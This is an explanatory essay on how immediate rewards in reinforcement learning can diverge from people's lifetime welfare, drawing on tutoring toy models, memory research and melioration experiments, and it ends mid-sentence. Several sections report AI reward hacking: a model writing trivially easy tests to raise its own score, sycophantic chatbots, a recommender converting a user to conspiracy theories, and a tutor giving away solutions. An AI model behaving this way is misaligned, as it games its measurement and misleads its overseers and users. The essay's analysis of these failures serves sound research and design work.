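# Immediate rewards and delayed benefits: training and judging a policy for lifetime welfare

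## How a reward measured now can work against benefits that come later

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs, the recommender systems that choose what people see online, and the large language models behind chatbots. Most of these systems are meant to benefit people, and the benefit often comes long after the action that caused it. But the reward has to be measured during training, so designers tend to use what they can measure immediately, such as a click, a rating at the end of a conversation, or the score on today's test.

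An immediate reward is usually related to the delayed benefit, which is why people use it. A student who rates a lesson highly, for example, has often learned something from it. But this link can fail, and then a system gets steadily better at earning its reward while the people it serves do worse over their lives as a whole (their lifetime welfare) than they would have under a system with lower scores.

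A learner may fail to produce a later benefit because it ignores a benefit that was recorded, because nobody recorded the benefit, or because the learner's own actions distorted the record. Making the learner look further ahead helps in the first case and does nothing in the second. It can do harm when the learner is able to distort the record.

### States, rewards and returns

A state is the situation in which the learner has to choose, an action is something it can do there, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. For a tutor the state might include the problem on the table and what the student already understands, and the actions might be to give the answer or to ask a question. A reward follows each action. What the learner tries to maximise, however, is usually the return, the total of present and later rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction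 to the field, writes the return from time t onwards as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at time t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so at γ = 0.9 the second reward in the sum has a weight of 0.9 and the third 0.81. All rewards count in full at γ = 1, while at γ = 0 the learner is myopic, meaning that only the reward of its next action counts. As a rule of thumb, a discounted learner takes into account rewards up to about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead (its effective horizon), or roughly ten steps at γ = 0.9.

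The same text gives the example of a drone that serves high-priority users. Hovering above a dense cluster of them earns a high reward now, while flying to a charging station earns less now but may bring a higher return. To choose well, the drone needs a value function, which estimates the return it can expect from each state onwards under a given policy. When the drone is above its users with a nearly flat battery, its state has a high immediate reward but a low value.

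Designers can easily confuse reward with value when they specify what a system should aim for, because a useful intermediate step seems worth rewarding. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a small confusion of this kind does great damage. An agent can stop at an instrumental goal, which matters only as a way of reaching something else, or go on to the terminal goal, which is what its designers want. The terminal goal gives a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers attach even a slight reward to the instrumental goal itself, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever.

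Designers seldom have the true reward, so they train on a proxy reward, a measured signal that stands in for what they want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count a proxy as misspecified when it doesn't rank the system's outputs in the same order as the true objective would. Order is the right criterion because a rating that is two points too high for every answer still shows which answer is better.

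A bad proxy can lead to reward hacking, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define in *MONA* as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Their everyday example is a chatbot that tells users what they would like to hear after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. The definition does not require intent to cheat, so a policy can meet it simply by doing what it is rewarded for.

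### A tutor who can tell or teach

Suppose a tutor has ten sessions with one student. In each session the tutor can tell (give the student a worked answer) or teach (make the student work it out). Telling earns a rating of 8. Teaching is harder and earns only 5, but it adds 1 to the rating of every later session, because a student who understands more gets more out of them. Assume that each rating equals the true benefit of that session to the student, and that ratings have no upper limit. The assumption about benefit is generous, but it rules out inaccurate ratings as the cause of any failure that follows.

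A tutor who always tells collects 80 points. Teaching in session t loses 3 points immediately and gains 1 point in each of the 10−t remaining sessions. Teaching in the first session therefore loses 3 points and gains 9, while teaching in the sixth loses 3 and gains 4. In the seventh session the loss and the gain are both 3, so the choice makes no difference, and from the eighth session on, teaching loses more than it gains. One best plan is to teach in the first six sessions and tell in the last four.

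| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Teach six times, then tell | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 101 |

Teaching in all ten sessions gives a total of 95. This is more than always telling gives but less than 101, because teaching in the last few sessions leaves no time for later benefits to make up for the lower immediate reward.

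A learner trained to consider only the current session compares 8 points for telling with 5 for teaching, so it tells. The comparison is the same in the next session. Even if someone else had already taught the student six times, the learner would compare 14 with 11 and still tell. It never teaches, and it finishes 21 points below the best possible total.

The ratings here are sound, and a supervisor who added up all ten would rank the two plans correctly. The record includes the later benefit, but the learner's sum omits it. The solution is to make the learner count the later sessions, with a discount factor above the threshold at which the gains outweigh the 3 points. The learner will also have to attribute part of a good rating in session nine to the teaching in session two. This problem, called credit assignment, can be hard, but the record contains the information needed to solve it.

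### When the benefit comes after the last rating

In a variant of this example, the gain from teaching appears after the course has ended rather than in later sessions. It shows in next year's classes or at work, when nobody is collecting ratings. Each session of teaching eventually adds 6 points of benefit. Always telling still produces 80 points in ratings and 80 in benefit, while always teaching produces 50 in ratings and 110 in benefit.

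Even with γ set to 1, unlimited training and a perfect model of how the student's ratings come about, the learner will choose telling in all ten sessions, because that policy has the highest return. The 60 points of later benefit appear in no term of the sum, so no choice of weights can include them. A more capable learner would only reach the same wrong policy sooner. The proxy is therefore misspecified by the test of Wang and colleagues, because it ranks telling above teaching when teaching is actually better.

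*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classifies this problem as an error of scope, in which the proxy measures the right thing over too small a domain of time or space. In its example, a city finds it too costly to monitor traffic speed everywhere, so it monitors only the highways, and congestion moves to the local streets. Ratings that stop on the last day of a course make the same error in time rather than space. The researchers trained agents on a range of faulty proxies and scored them on the true reward. A proxy that tracked speed only near a merge led to misaligned behaviour.

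Chatbots that give people advice about their lives are a current example. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that preference labels usually come from a single session, in which a rater says which of two responses is better. Regret, or progress towards a goal, shows up days or weeks later, and the companies that run these chatbots rarely observe whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it. Training therefore relies on more plentiful signals, such as engagement and perceived helpfulness.

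They describe the difficulty as credit assignment, which seems only half right. Credit assignment starts from a late reward and works out which earlier actions led to it. If nobody has followed up, there is no late reward to start from, and a better algorithm can't help. One of their proposals addresses the missing measurement more directly. They would ask users who have opted in how things turned out, days or weeks later, and use the answers for evaluation first and for training only where they prove valid.

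### When the policy can move the rating

So far the tutor has influenced ratings only by helping the student more or less. A real tutor can also influence them in other ways, most obviously by flattery. Once a policy can raise its ratings without helping the student more, foresight no longer makes it better for the student. A myopic tutor will flatter when that raises the immediate rating, but a farsighted tutor can also accept slightly lower ratings early on to make the student a more lenient rater for the rest of the course.

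*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two small models. In the first, a recommender can serve clickbait, which earns more reward today but leaves users disillusioned later. A learner with a one-step horizon always serves clickbait, while one with a longer horizon does not. Avoiding clickbait was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In the second model, the system can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it changes him, and he scores each later exposure at +100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

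These models show that a longer horizon can make a policy safer in some cases and less safe in others, so there is no general answer to whether a longer horizon is safer. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers to make a point, so the models don't show how often each pattern occurs in deployed systems.

Farquhar and colleagues found that training a language model to account for later rewards can do harm. The model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote the code, and its score depended partly on its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the first step for the results of the second, produced tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The measured score was high, but the score on separate, high-quality tests was low. When training optimised each step only for its own reward, the measured score was lower but the code was much better. Shortsightedness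 therefore helped this system, although it caused the whole problem for the tutor with honest ratings.

### The same choice in trained tutors

Education researchers call the choice between telling and teaching the assistance dilemma. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained language models as mathematics tutors, using another language model as a simulated student that did not itself learn during the training. Their account includes all three causes.

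Ordinary chatbot training rewards the helpfulness of the next reply, so a direct answer gets a higher reward than a question whose use becomes clear several turns later. Macina and colleagues instead give the tutor one reward for a whole dialogue of up to 22 turns.

An earlier system, TutorRL, produced a distorted record of learning because it tested the student on the same problem the student and tutor had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view. The tutor could therefore raise the measured learning directly by stating the solution. Macina and colleagues test the student on a new variant of the problem and hide everything the tutor wrote, so the score can rise only through what the student wrote in its own turns.

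The tutor's reward still covers only a single problem. Skilled tutors gradually withdraw support and have the student work alone, which benefits the student over several problems. In the trained tutor, this move dropped to 0.0% of all moves, because there was no later problem in which it could have earned a reward.

Perhaps the most useful finding for a designer is that the tutor kept giving away solutions even after the researchers repaired the measurement so that doing so no longer raised its score. A version trained without a penalty for giving away solutions or making false statements gave the solution away in 61% of dialogues, against 31% with the penalty. The measured learning gains were nearly identical, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. The simulated student did about as well on the new problem whether it had copied the reasoning or worked it out itself. The researchers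 conclude that training does not remove a behavior that doesn't lower the score, even if the behavior no longer raises it.

The exact percentages call for some caution because they come from one training run per version at one model size, and because the student was a program without a child's working memory or moods. But the reasoning behind the result does not depend on those details.

### Working out which cause is at work

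If the later benefit is recorded but the learner ignores it, the reward signal can stay as it is, and the learner needs a higher discount factor, longer episodes or better credit assignment. None of these changes help if nobody has recorded the benefit. In that case, someone has to measure the late outcome or find a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts it. If the policy can distort the record, the designers need to protect the measurement or limit how far ahead the learner optimizes. Raising the discount factor before doing either is worse than changing nothing.

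Three questions separate the cases.

1. Picture two people with the same history up to the last measurement, one of whom benefits afterwards while the other does not. Would any number that reaches the training process differ between them? If not, the benefit is unrecorded.
2. If a number would differ, does it count towards the action that caused it? The things to check are where an episode ends and how steeply the discount falls. A simple test is to add up the logged rewards of each candidate policy over the whole period with no discount. If the ranking flips, as it does when the tutor's 8 against 5 becomes 80 against 101, the learner has been ignoring something on record.
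3. Could the policy push the number up while the benefit stays where it is or falls? This calls for a second measurement that the policy had no hand in, such as the separate tests that Farquhar and colleagues used.

A gap between the two measurements is not conclusive, because an unrecorded benefit can also produce one. Varying the horizon helps identify the cause, preferably in simulation, where a bad policy harms nobody. If a longer horizon narrows the gap, the learner was neglecting later rewards that were already recorded. If the gap widens, the policy is probably influencing what gets recorded. If the gap barely changes, the most likely explanation is a missing measurement, though a policy can also influence the record in ways that raise the reward within a single step, and that effect would appear at every horizon.

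Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in core courses and requires them to take follow-on courses however they did in the introductory ones. All sections of a course take the same exam, and mathematics professors divide the marking by question, so a lenient professor cannot raise their own class's grades. Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus got better student evaluations, but their students did worse on average in later, more advanced courses. The calculus professor whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth on student evaluations and seventh on scores in the introductory course.

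Someone with only the evaluations and the current exam could not have seen the later harm. But the academy also had the later grades, and when Carrell and West joined the two sets of records, they showed that the delayed benefit was in the records but the usual measures ignored it. At a university where students choose their courses and can drop a subject, many of those later grades would never exist.

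Professors at the academy could also influence the measure, because they all saw the exam in advance and could spend class time on whatever raised that day's scores. Judging them by grades in follow-on courses would extend the period measured but leave this problem in place, since the teachers of those courses see their exams in advance too. Carrell and West point to a pay scheme by Barlevy and Neal that requires entirely new questions on every test, so that coaching students on old questions earns a teacher nothing.

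## Stating what the reward is meant to serve

Carrell and West had to decide which grades mattered before they could say that some popular calculus professors served their students badly. Designers who want a system to improve people's lives face a larger decision of the same kind: they must state how the good and bad moments of a life combine, and whether later moments count as much as earlier ones. Then they must find out whether a reward can express their answer.

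### Adding up the moments

On the simplest account, lifetime welfare is the sum of momentary welfare, and it makes no difference when the good moments come. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, a classic of utilitarian philosophy, held that nobody should choose a smaller good now over a greater good later. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out what else someone has to accept in order to add up moments. They start with the pleasantness of each moment and look for a rule that gives the total value of a longer experience. They propose three conditions:

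- Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of the experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

These conditions hold if and only if the total is a sum over time of some value attached to each moment, where the value never falls as the moment gets more pleasant. A plain sum of pleasantness also requires that adding the same amount of pleasantness to two experiences, for the same length of time, never changes which is better.

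A long afternoon walk is more appealing after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis, so its value seems to depend on what came before, contrary to the third condition. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the morning changes how pleasant the walk is, and a measurement taken during the walk already includes that effect. They limit the theory to cases where someone has separately judged that pleasantness is what matters. The theory also assumes a constant scale, which they admit is doubtful when comparing a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. This doubt seriously limits the theory's use for adding up welfare over a lifetime.

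Take two lives, each with ten periods of equal length. Momentary welfare goes up from 1 to 10 in the rising life and down from 10 to 1 in the falling life, changing by 1 each period. Welfare adds up to 55 in both, so if lifetime welfare is the sum of momentary welfare, the two lives are equally good.

### Whether order and meaning matter

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and setbacks in early adulthood, followed by success and a peaceful retirement, and the other runs the opposite way. Velleman thinks most people would call the rising life better. He doesn't insist on this verdict, but he argues that it's reasonable to consider, and that adding up well-being over time rules it out in advance.

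A defender of the sum can answer that people imagine the case wrongly, perhaps by assuming that adults' joys and miseries are more intense than children's, so that the two totals aren't equal in their minds. Velleman doubts this. He expects, though he has no survey to support it, that people asked for their reasons would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse.

His argument from meaning is stronger, and it doesn't depend on a preference for late rewards. Suppose a politician can have ten years of success in their thirties or in their fifties, and knows nothing else about either life. Velleman suspects they would be indifferent. They would care if they learned that the later success ends a long struggle, or that the early one comes just before a collapse. Even the pattern of ups and downs doesn't fully determine a life's value. Years of fruitless campaigning might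 end in an election victory or in a lottery win that makes the person equally happy, but only the victory makes the campaigning worthwhile. Velleman concludes that no formula applied to amounts of momentary welfare, however it weights them, can give the value of a life. In effect he rejects the third condition, since the same bad decade can count for more or less depending on what follows.

A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends adding up welfare over a lifetime. It holds that no period of life inherently counts for less than another, and that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. On this view, the elected politician may well have the better life, but only if knowing that the effort paid off makes them feel better.

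Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, asks what best explains the appeal of a life that improves over time. If the upward slope itself matters, a designer could capture it with a bonus for improvement, but if the appeal comes from effort leading to success, the designer has to record which efforts led to which successes.

The designer can often leave the dispute unresolved. In the tutor example, teaching six times and then telling scores 101 points, against 80 for always telling, and its sessions also get better over time, so both accounts favour it. The accounts conflict when the option with the higher total follows the worse course over time, such as from a pleasant first year to a miserable last one.

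### Why memory does not settle it

What people remember differs systematically from what they experienced, so we can't skip this argument by asking them afterwards how things went.

In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had colonoscopy patients report their pain every 60 seconds and later rate the total pain. The average of the worst pain and the pain near the end correlated at 0.67 with the later rating. The length of the procedure correlated at only 0.03, although it varied widely (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13).

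In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) report a randomised trial of 682 patients that tested whether doctors could use this pattern. For half the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. These patients reported less pain at the end (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). Over the following years, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. After the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher, but the plausible range was 2% to 96%.

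A laboratory experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe isolates the error more cleanly. In one trial, participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% of 32 people chose the longer one, as did 65% of 37 others in a replication. They chose the longer trial, despite its additional pain, because they disliked the memory of it less.

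This is weak support for the view that a rising life is better, because the participants weren't judging one trial to be a better story. In unpublished experiments, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always chose the short one.

Memory still carries a good deal of information. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between later evaluations and the peak and end of an experience. The average over the whole experience predicted the evaluations about as well. Duration had almost no effect, which is a problem when adding up welfare over time, because ten good years should count for more than one. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an experience lasted and how good it was on average. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025),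 in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, studied 1,889 people in everyday life and found that peaks and endings disproportionately influenced how people judged their past well-being, but the size of the effect depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

A policy trained on remembered welfare could therefore earn more reward by improving how experiences end. A tutor might finish every session with an easy problem, whatever the student needed. Such tricks can have good results, since a patient who remembers a procedure as less unpleasant may return for a screening that saves their life. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that prolonging a procedure for this reason without telling the patient is still unacceptably paternalistic. Telling the patient might remove the effect, but nobody has tested whether it does.

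### Whether later welfare should count for less

Many economists think it is rational to give less weight to later welfare. Kahneman and colleagues accept that immediate outcomes carry more weight for someone making a decision, but they see no reason to judge a whole experience from its first moment, or from any other date. Discounting also favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term costs, including many self-destructive habits.

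The two lives show how much the choice matters. Suppose each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

| Way of scoring | Rising life (1 to 10) | Falling life (10 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 55 | 55 |
| Sum with each later period weighted by a further 0.9 | 30.3 | 41.4 |
| Average of the best period and the last | 10 | 5.5 |

The discount makes the falling life clearly better, the opposite of what Velleman expects most people to judge. The last row applies the pattern from the memory studies to a whole life. That is a stretch, because most of those experiments lasted minutes, but it shows that a designer can get any of three rankings from the same ten numbers.

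Uncertainty is a good reason to give a later benefit less weight, as Sidgwick accepted. If someone has a 1% chance of dying each year, a benefit thirty years away has about a 74% chance of reaching them, and its expected value falls in proportion. A discount of 5% a year for delay alone would cut the benefit's value to 21%. Designers should include the risk of death in their predictions, where they can check it, and not count it again in the discount.

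Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory and continuing intentions, and that this connection usually weakens with time. A person might then reasonably care less about their distant future self. But Parfit also thought that great imprudence could be morally wrong, because it resembles harming someone else. His argument therefore gives little support to a designer who wants to discount the tutor's effects on the student at sixty, since those effects still count even if the student is by then almost another person.

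One can also object that people have a right to their own time preferences, so a tutor shouldn't overrule a student who wants an easy term and accepts a harder career later. This is a good argument for letting students decide how the tutor treats them, but a weaker one about how well their lives will go. The same person may weigh those years differently at forty, and there is no special reason to measure their welfare by the preference they had at twenty. Velleman adds that taking a smaller benefit sooner can be prudent if it makes for a better life as a whole.

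### What a sum of rewards can express

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this claim for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward, whether a task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For example, a robot on a grid might be required to choose any one of four directions and always move that way. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

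The same problem can arise in just two lessons. Suppose a tutor teaches fractions and then decimals, and can use diagram A or diagram B in each lesson. Either diagram is fine, but switching confuses the student. A Markov reward assigns one number to each diagram in each lesson, four in all. The consistent plans, AA and BB, together use each number once, as do the switching plans, AB and BA, so the two pairs have equal totals. Whatever numbers the designer picks, at least one switching plan must score at least as high as one of the consistent plans.

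Adding history to the state fixes this. If the state in the second lesson includes the diagram from the first, the designer can reward a match. The designer can also use history to favor the rising life, by rewarding each period with its welfare plus b times the change since the period before, where b is the weight given to improvement. The changes add up to the last period's welfare minus the first's, so the rising life scores 55 + 9b and the falling life 55 − 9b.

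Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, showed how far this method extends. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and begin with four standard conditions on rational preference:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
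- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when everything else in the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Any preferences that meet these conditions give each history a utility, a number that ranks it. The designer can set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. Velleman denies that amounts of momentary welfare determine the value of a life, but rewards set this way can still express his view, because a history can also record that the campaigning led to the victory.

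A tutor who chooses between telling and teaching in each of thirty sessions can produce more than a billion different histories, and Bowling and colleagues note that a reward based on all of them may be impossible to compute. In practice a designer has to base the reward on a summary of the history, such as how often the tutor has taught and whether the student solved the last problem alone.

For rewards that don't depend on history, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on the event. So two equally good futures must stay equally good after any event. Velleman's example of the politician violates this condition. High office and lottery winnings might be equally good for someone who never campaigned, but not for someone who has spent twenty years trying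 to get elected. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that even when preferences don't depend on the past, a plain sum of rewards is enough to represent them only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity condition.

A single reward cannot express some goals, even when the state includes the full history. Velleman suggests that certain bad turns in a life may be impossible to offset with any amount of pleasure elsewhere. Anyone who holds that view strictly would refuse even the smallest risk of such a turn for slightly more pleasure, which violates continuity. Completeness fails if someone cannot rank a life of art against a life of medicine but doesn't find them equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who believes welfare includes such values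 should keep several measures, or set limits that no reward can outweigh.

Abel and colleagues provide a fast algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a given task or reports that none exists. It requires a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for a human life. A designer can still try it on a toy version, but will probably find that some tasks have no matching reward. Abel and colleagues randomly generated sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward.

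### A target that designers can use

Anderson and colleagues propose a target that does not depend on philosophers agreeing. They want companies to offer at least one chatbot mode that users can choose for help with their lives. Companies would judge this mode by outcomes over the following days, weeks or longer, including less regret, steady progress towards the user's goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. For studies of whole groups they suggest existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would keep immediate preference as the objective for tasks like coding and summarising, where the user can judge success at once.

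Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but repeating it for several weeks can delay the user from looking at the situation honestly, and rating each reply separately would not penalise this. Anderson and colleagues would instead compare whole conversations by how they turned out. They would also treat helpfulness, truthfulness, support and the user's agency as separate objectives, which suits goods that can't be reduced to one number.

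Regret would be a poor target by itself because it relies on memory, and people can regret only what they know they missed. A tutor who never mentions the advanced course will hear few regrets about skipping it. A better target for the tutor would combine what the student can do without help a year after tutoring ends with how far they have got by then with goals they chose at the start. Later benefits would be discounted only for the chance that they never arrive, and no later gain could justify distress above a set limit during the tutoring. People who think lifetime welfare is the sum of its moments and people who think the shape of a life matters could both accept this target, though neither would call it a full account of a good life.

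Any such target can be criticized as paternalistic. People disagree about what makes a life go well, and a company that trains a chatbot to improve lives has to build in some answer. The chatbot's coaching could also become coercive. Anderson and colleagues respond by letting the user decide whether the system acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks things through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the system disagrees, it gives a short reason based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or leave the mode. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and interface design still steer people, and they want auditors to examine those too.

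This answer is convincing for users who know what they have chosen. But because users have the right to leave, someone who picks the coach on a calm morning can switch to the concierge that evening, as soon as the coaching becomes unpleasant. The company then has to decide which choice better reflects what the user wants.

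## What people's immediate choices say about their later welfare

A user who picks the coach in the morning and the concierge in the evening has made two conflicting choices. Most companies record only what people do in the moment, such as their clicks, purchases and time spent. This data costs almost nothing to collect because people produce it anyway. Economists call the preferences they infer from such behaviour revealed preferences. The inference works when people know what each option will do for them and choose accordingly.

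People's immediate choices often don't reflect what is good for them later. People may compare what the options offer now without noticing that today's choice changes what the options will offer tomorrow. They may know about a later benefit but give it too little weight when they choose, which is called present bias. Or they may feel a strong pull towards something they don't enjoy. All of these produce the same record, a click on the option that is worse for them, but they call for different remedies.

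### Choosing whatever pays more now

In a hypothetical game with two buttons, button A pays 3 + b coins and button B pays b coins, where b is how many of the player's last ten choices were B. In any round, A pays 3 coins more than B. But a player who always presses A keeps b at 0 and earns 3 coins a round, while one who always presses B soon raises b to 10 and earns 10 coins a round.

Each press of B loses 3 coins immediately and adds 1 coin to each of the next ten rounds, for a net gain of 7. For a player who starts from b = 0 and keeps pressing B, the button pays 0, then 1, then 2, and it takes seven rounds to catch up with someone who always presses A, at 21 coins each. A remains tempting later, because once b has reached 10, a single press of A pays 13, the highest payoff in the game.

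People choosing for themselves face a trade-off similar to that of the tutor who could tell or teach, and they often choose badly. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein used the term melioration for the habit of picking whichever option currently yields more and ignoring the effect on later yields. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) argue that this habit makes some choices predictably worse by the person's own preferences. Their examples include exercise, saving, freelance work and lottery tickets, where people make many small choices over a long period.

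Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, call the neglected effect an internality, by analogy with externalities such as pollution, which people impose on others. They describe a workaholic whose extra evenings at the office gradually make home life less pleasant. Work then becomes relatively more attractive, so the person works more as the harm grows. Someone who saw only the hours worked would infer that the person was growing more enthusiastic about the job.

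When a choice has no effect on later payoffs, melioration and maximising the total lead to the same behaviour. A click on one of two weather forecasts is therefore better evidence of what serves the user than a midnight click on the next episode of a show, which can leave the user tired the next day.

### What players do in the laboratory

Herrnstein and colleagues paid volunteers to play computer games of this kind, in which pressing either key made a coin drop. In one version, the difference between the keys' payoffs was constant and payoffs depended on the last ten choices, as in the game above. When the choices changed the value of the coins, players chose the shortsighted key about 31% of the time. They chose it about 78% of the time when every coin was worth one cent and the choices changed how long it took to fall.

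The researchers offer two explanations for this difference. The first is that a coin's value appears on the screen as a number, while players have to estimate a delay, so they find it harder to see how their earlier choices have changed it. The second is that impatience may matter more with delays, because a delay annoys players immediately, whereas they spend the money after the session. To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran a version in which each falling coin took a cent away. A player who impatiently chose the quicker coin would now do well, because that choice slowed all the later coins. Players came slightly closer to the best strategy than when they were earning coins, but chance could explain the improvement. Impatience seems to have played a small part at most.

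Explaining the game helped more. Without a hint, players made the shortsighted choice 86% of the time towards the end of the session. A vague hint that repeated choices might change the speed of payment lowered this to 73%, and a hint that named the key that speeded up both payoffs lowered it to 40%. Even with the clear hint, only three of twelve players came close to the best strategy. Some of those who ignored the hints said they didn't believe them, or had come to doubt them after seeing the results of their own choices.

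In another version, players came closer to the best strategy when payoffs depended on their last 6 choices than when they depended on their last 20. Both histories are short compared with the years over which a diet or a savings habit takes effect.

If people struggle because they can't see how their past choices have changed the situation, showing them the change should help. *Short-term gains, long-term pains* (Gureckis and Love, 2009) found that visual cues that matched the hidden state of the task helped people resist short-term rewards. In the coin game, such a cue could be a row of lights showing b. The cue has to be easy to interpret. Herrnstein and colleagues had tried an arrow that showed the share of recent presses, but they didn't tell players what moved it, and it made little difference. Reward points that help people plan can work similarly, by showing an action's later value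 at the moment of choice.

However, more information can make people's choices worse. In *You don't want to know what you're missing* (Otto and Love, 2010), people who were told what they would have earned from the option they passed up made much worse long-term choices. Suppose b is 6 in the coin game. A player who presses B receives 6 coins and learns that A would have paid 9. This is true, but it draws attention to the comparison that leads players to choose badly. A shop or an app that shows users what they are missing could have the same effect.

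### Impatience and ignorance

*Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) examines what players could have learned from the evidence they had, whereas most researchers had read melioration as a sign of impulsiveness or irrationality. Twelve students played 800 rounds of a similar game, in which each choice changed the probability of winning 2 cents. Seven favoured the shortsighted button and three favoured the better one. They earned $7.72 on average, whereas always pressing the better button would have earned about $10.67.

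The researchers then modelled an ideal learner that started with no knowledge of the rules. It had to work out how many past choices affected the payoff, which sequences were equivalent, and how likely a win was after each. Ten presses of two buttons can produce 1,024 sequences, but only the number of presses of each button matters. A learner that pressed at random needed more than 20,000 rounds to discover which button was worth more, which would take a person about 24 hours in the laboratory. Until then, melioration was the sensible strategy for maximising total earnings. The students also seemed to respond to evidence, since those whose results gave them more reason to favour the better button tended to choose it more.

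This is a strong argument against treating every shortsighted choice as impatience, but the figure of 20,000 depends on the setting. The payoffs in this game were random, and fixed payoffs like those in the coin game would be easier to learn from. The ideal learner also began without the simple assumptions that people bring to a new task, some of which are correct in this game. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the players who got the clear hint from Herrnstein and colleagues. Sims and colleagues point out that many smokers know the health risks and still smoke, and that their results don't show whether smoking is rational.

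A program can make the same mistake without any impatience. Suppose its state leaves out b, so that it treats every round as the same situation, and it presses buttons at random while it learns. It will then predict the same future rewards after either button, so A will come out 3 coins ahead whatever the discount factor γ. To fix this, the designer has to add b to the state.

The same distinction applies to people. An impatient player understands what b does and presses A anyway, while an uninformed player would switch to B if they learned the rule. Both make the same clicks, but a designer can tell them apart by making the consequences easy to see for a random group of users. If many of them change their behaviour, their earlier clicks were poor evidence of what they wanted. If they don't, they may be impatient, or they may not believe what they were shown.

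### Plans that people reverse

People also make choices they had decided against, even when they fully understood the consequences. The psychiatrist George Ainslie predicted that someone who prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one will switch to the smaller one as both draw near. Animals do this, and so do people when the reward is immediate comfort, such as relief from a loud noise. But people did not switch when the rewards were small amounts of money paid during a single session, which fits the small role of impatience in the coin experiments.

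A constant discount factor can't explain such a reversal. Each day of waiting changes the weight of the cost and the benefit in the same proportion, so if the benefit outweighs the cost on Monday, it still does on Tuesday. The economist David Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a model that gives the present a special status. A person values a course of action at

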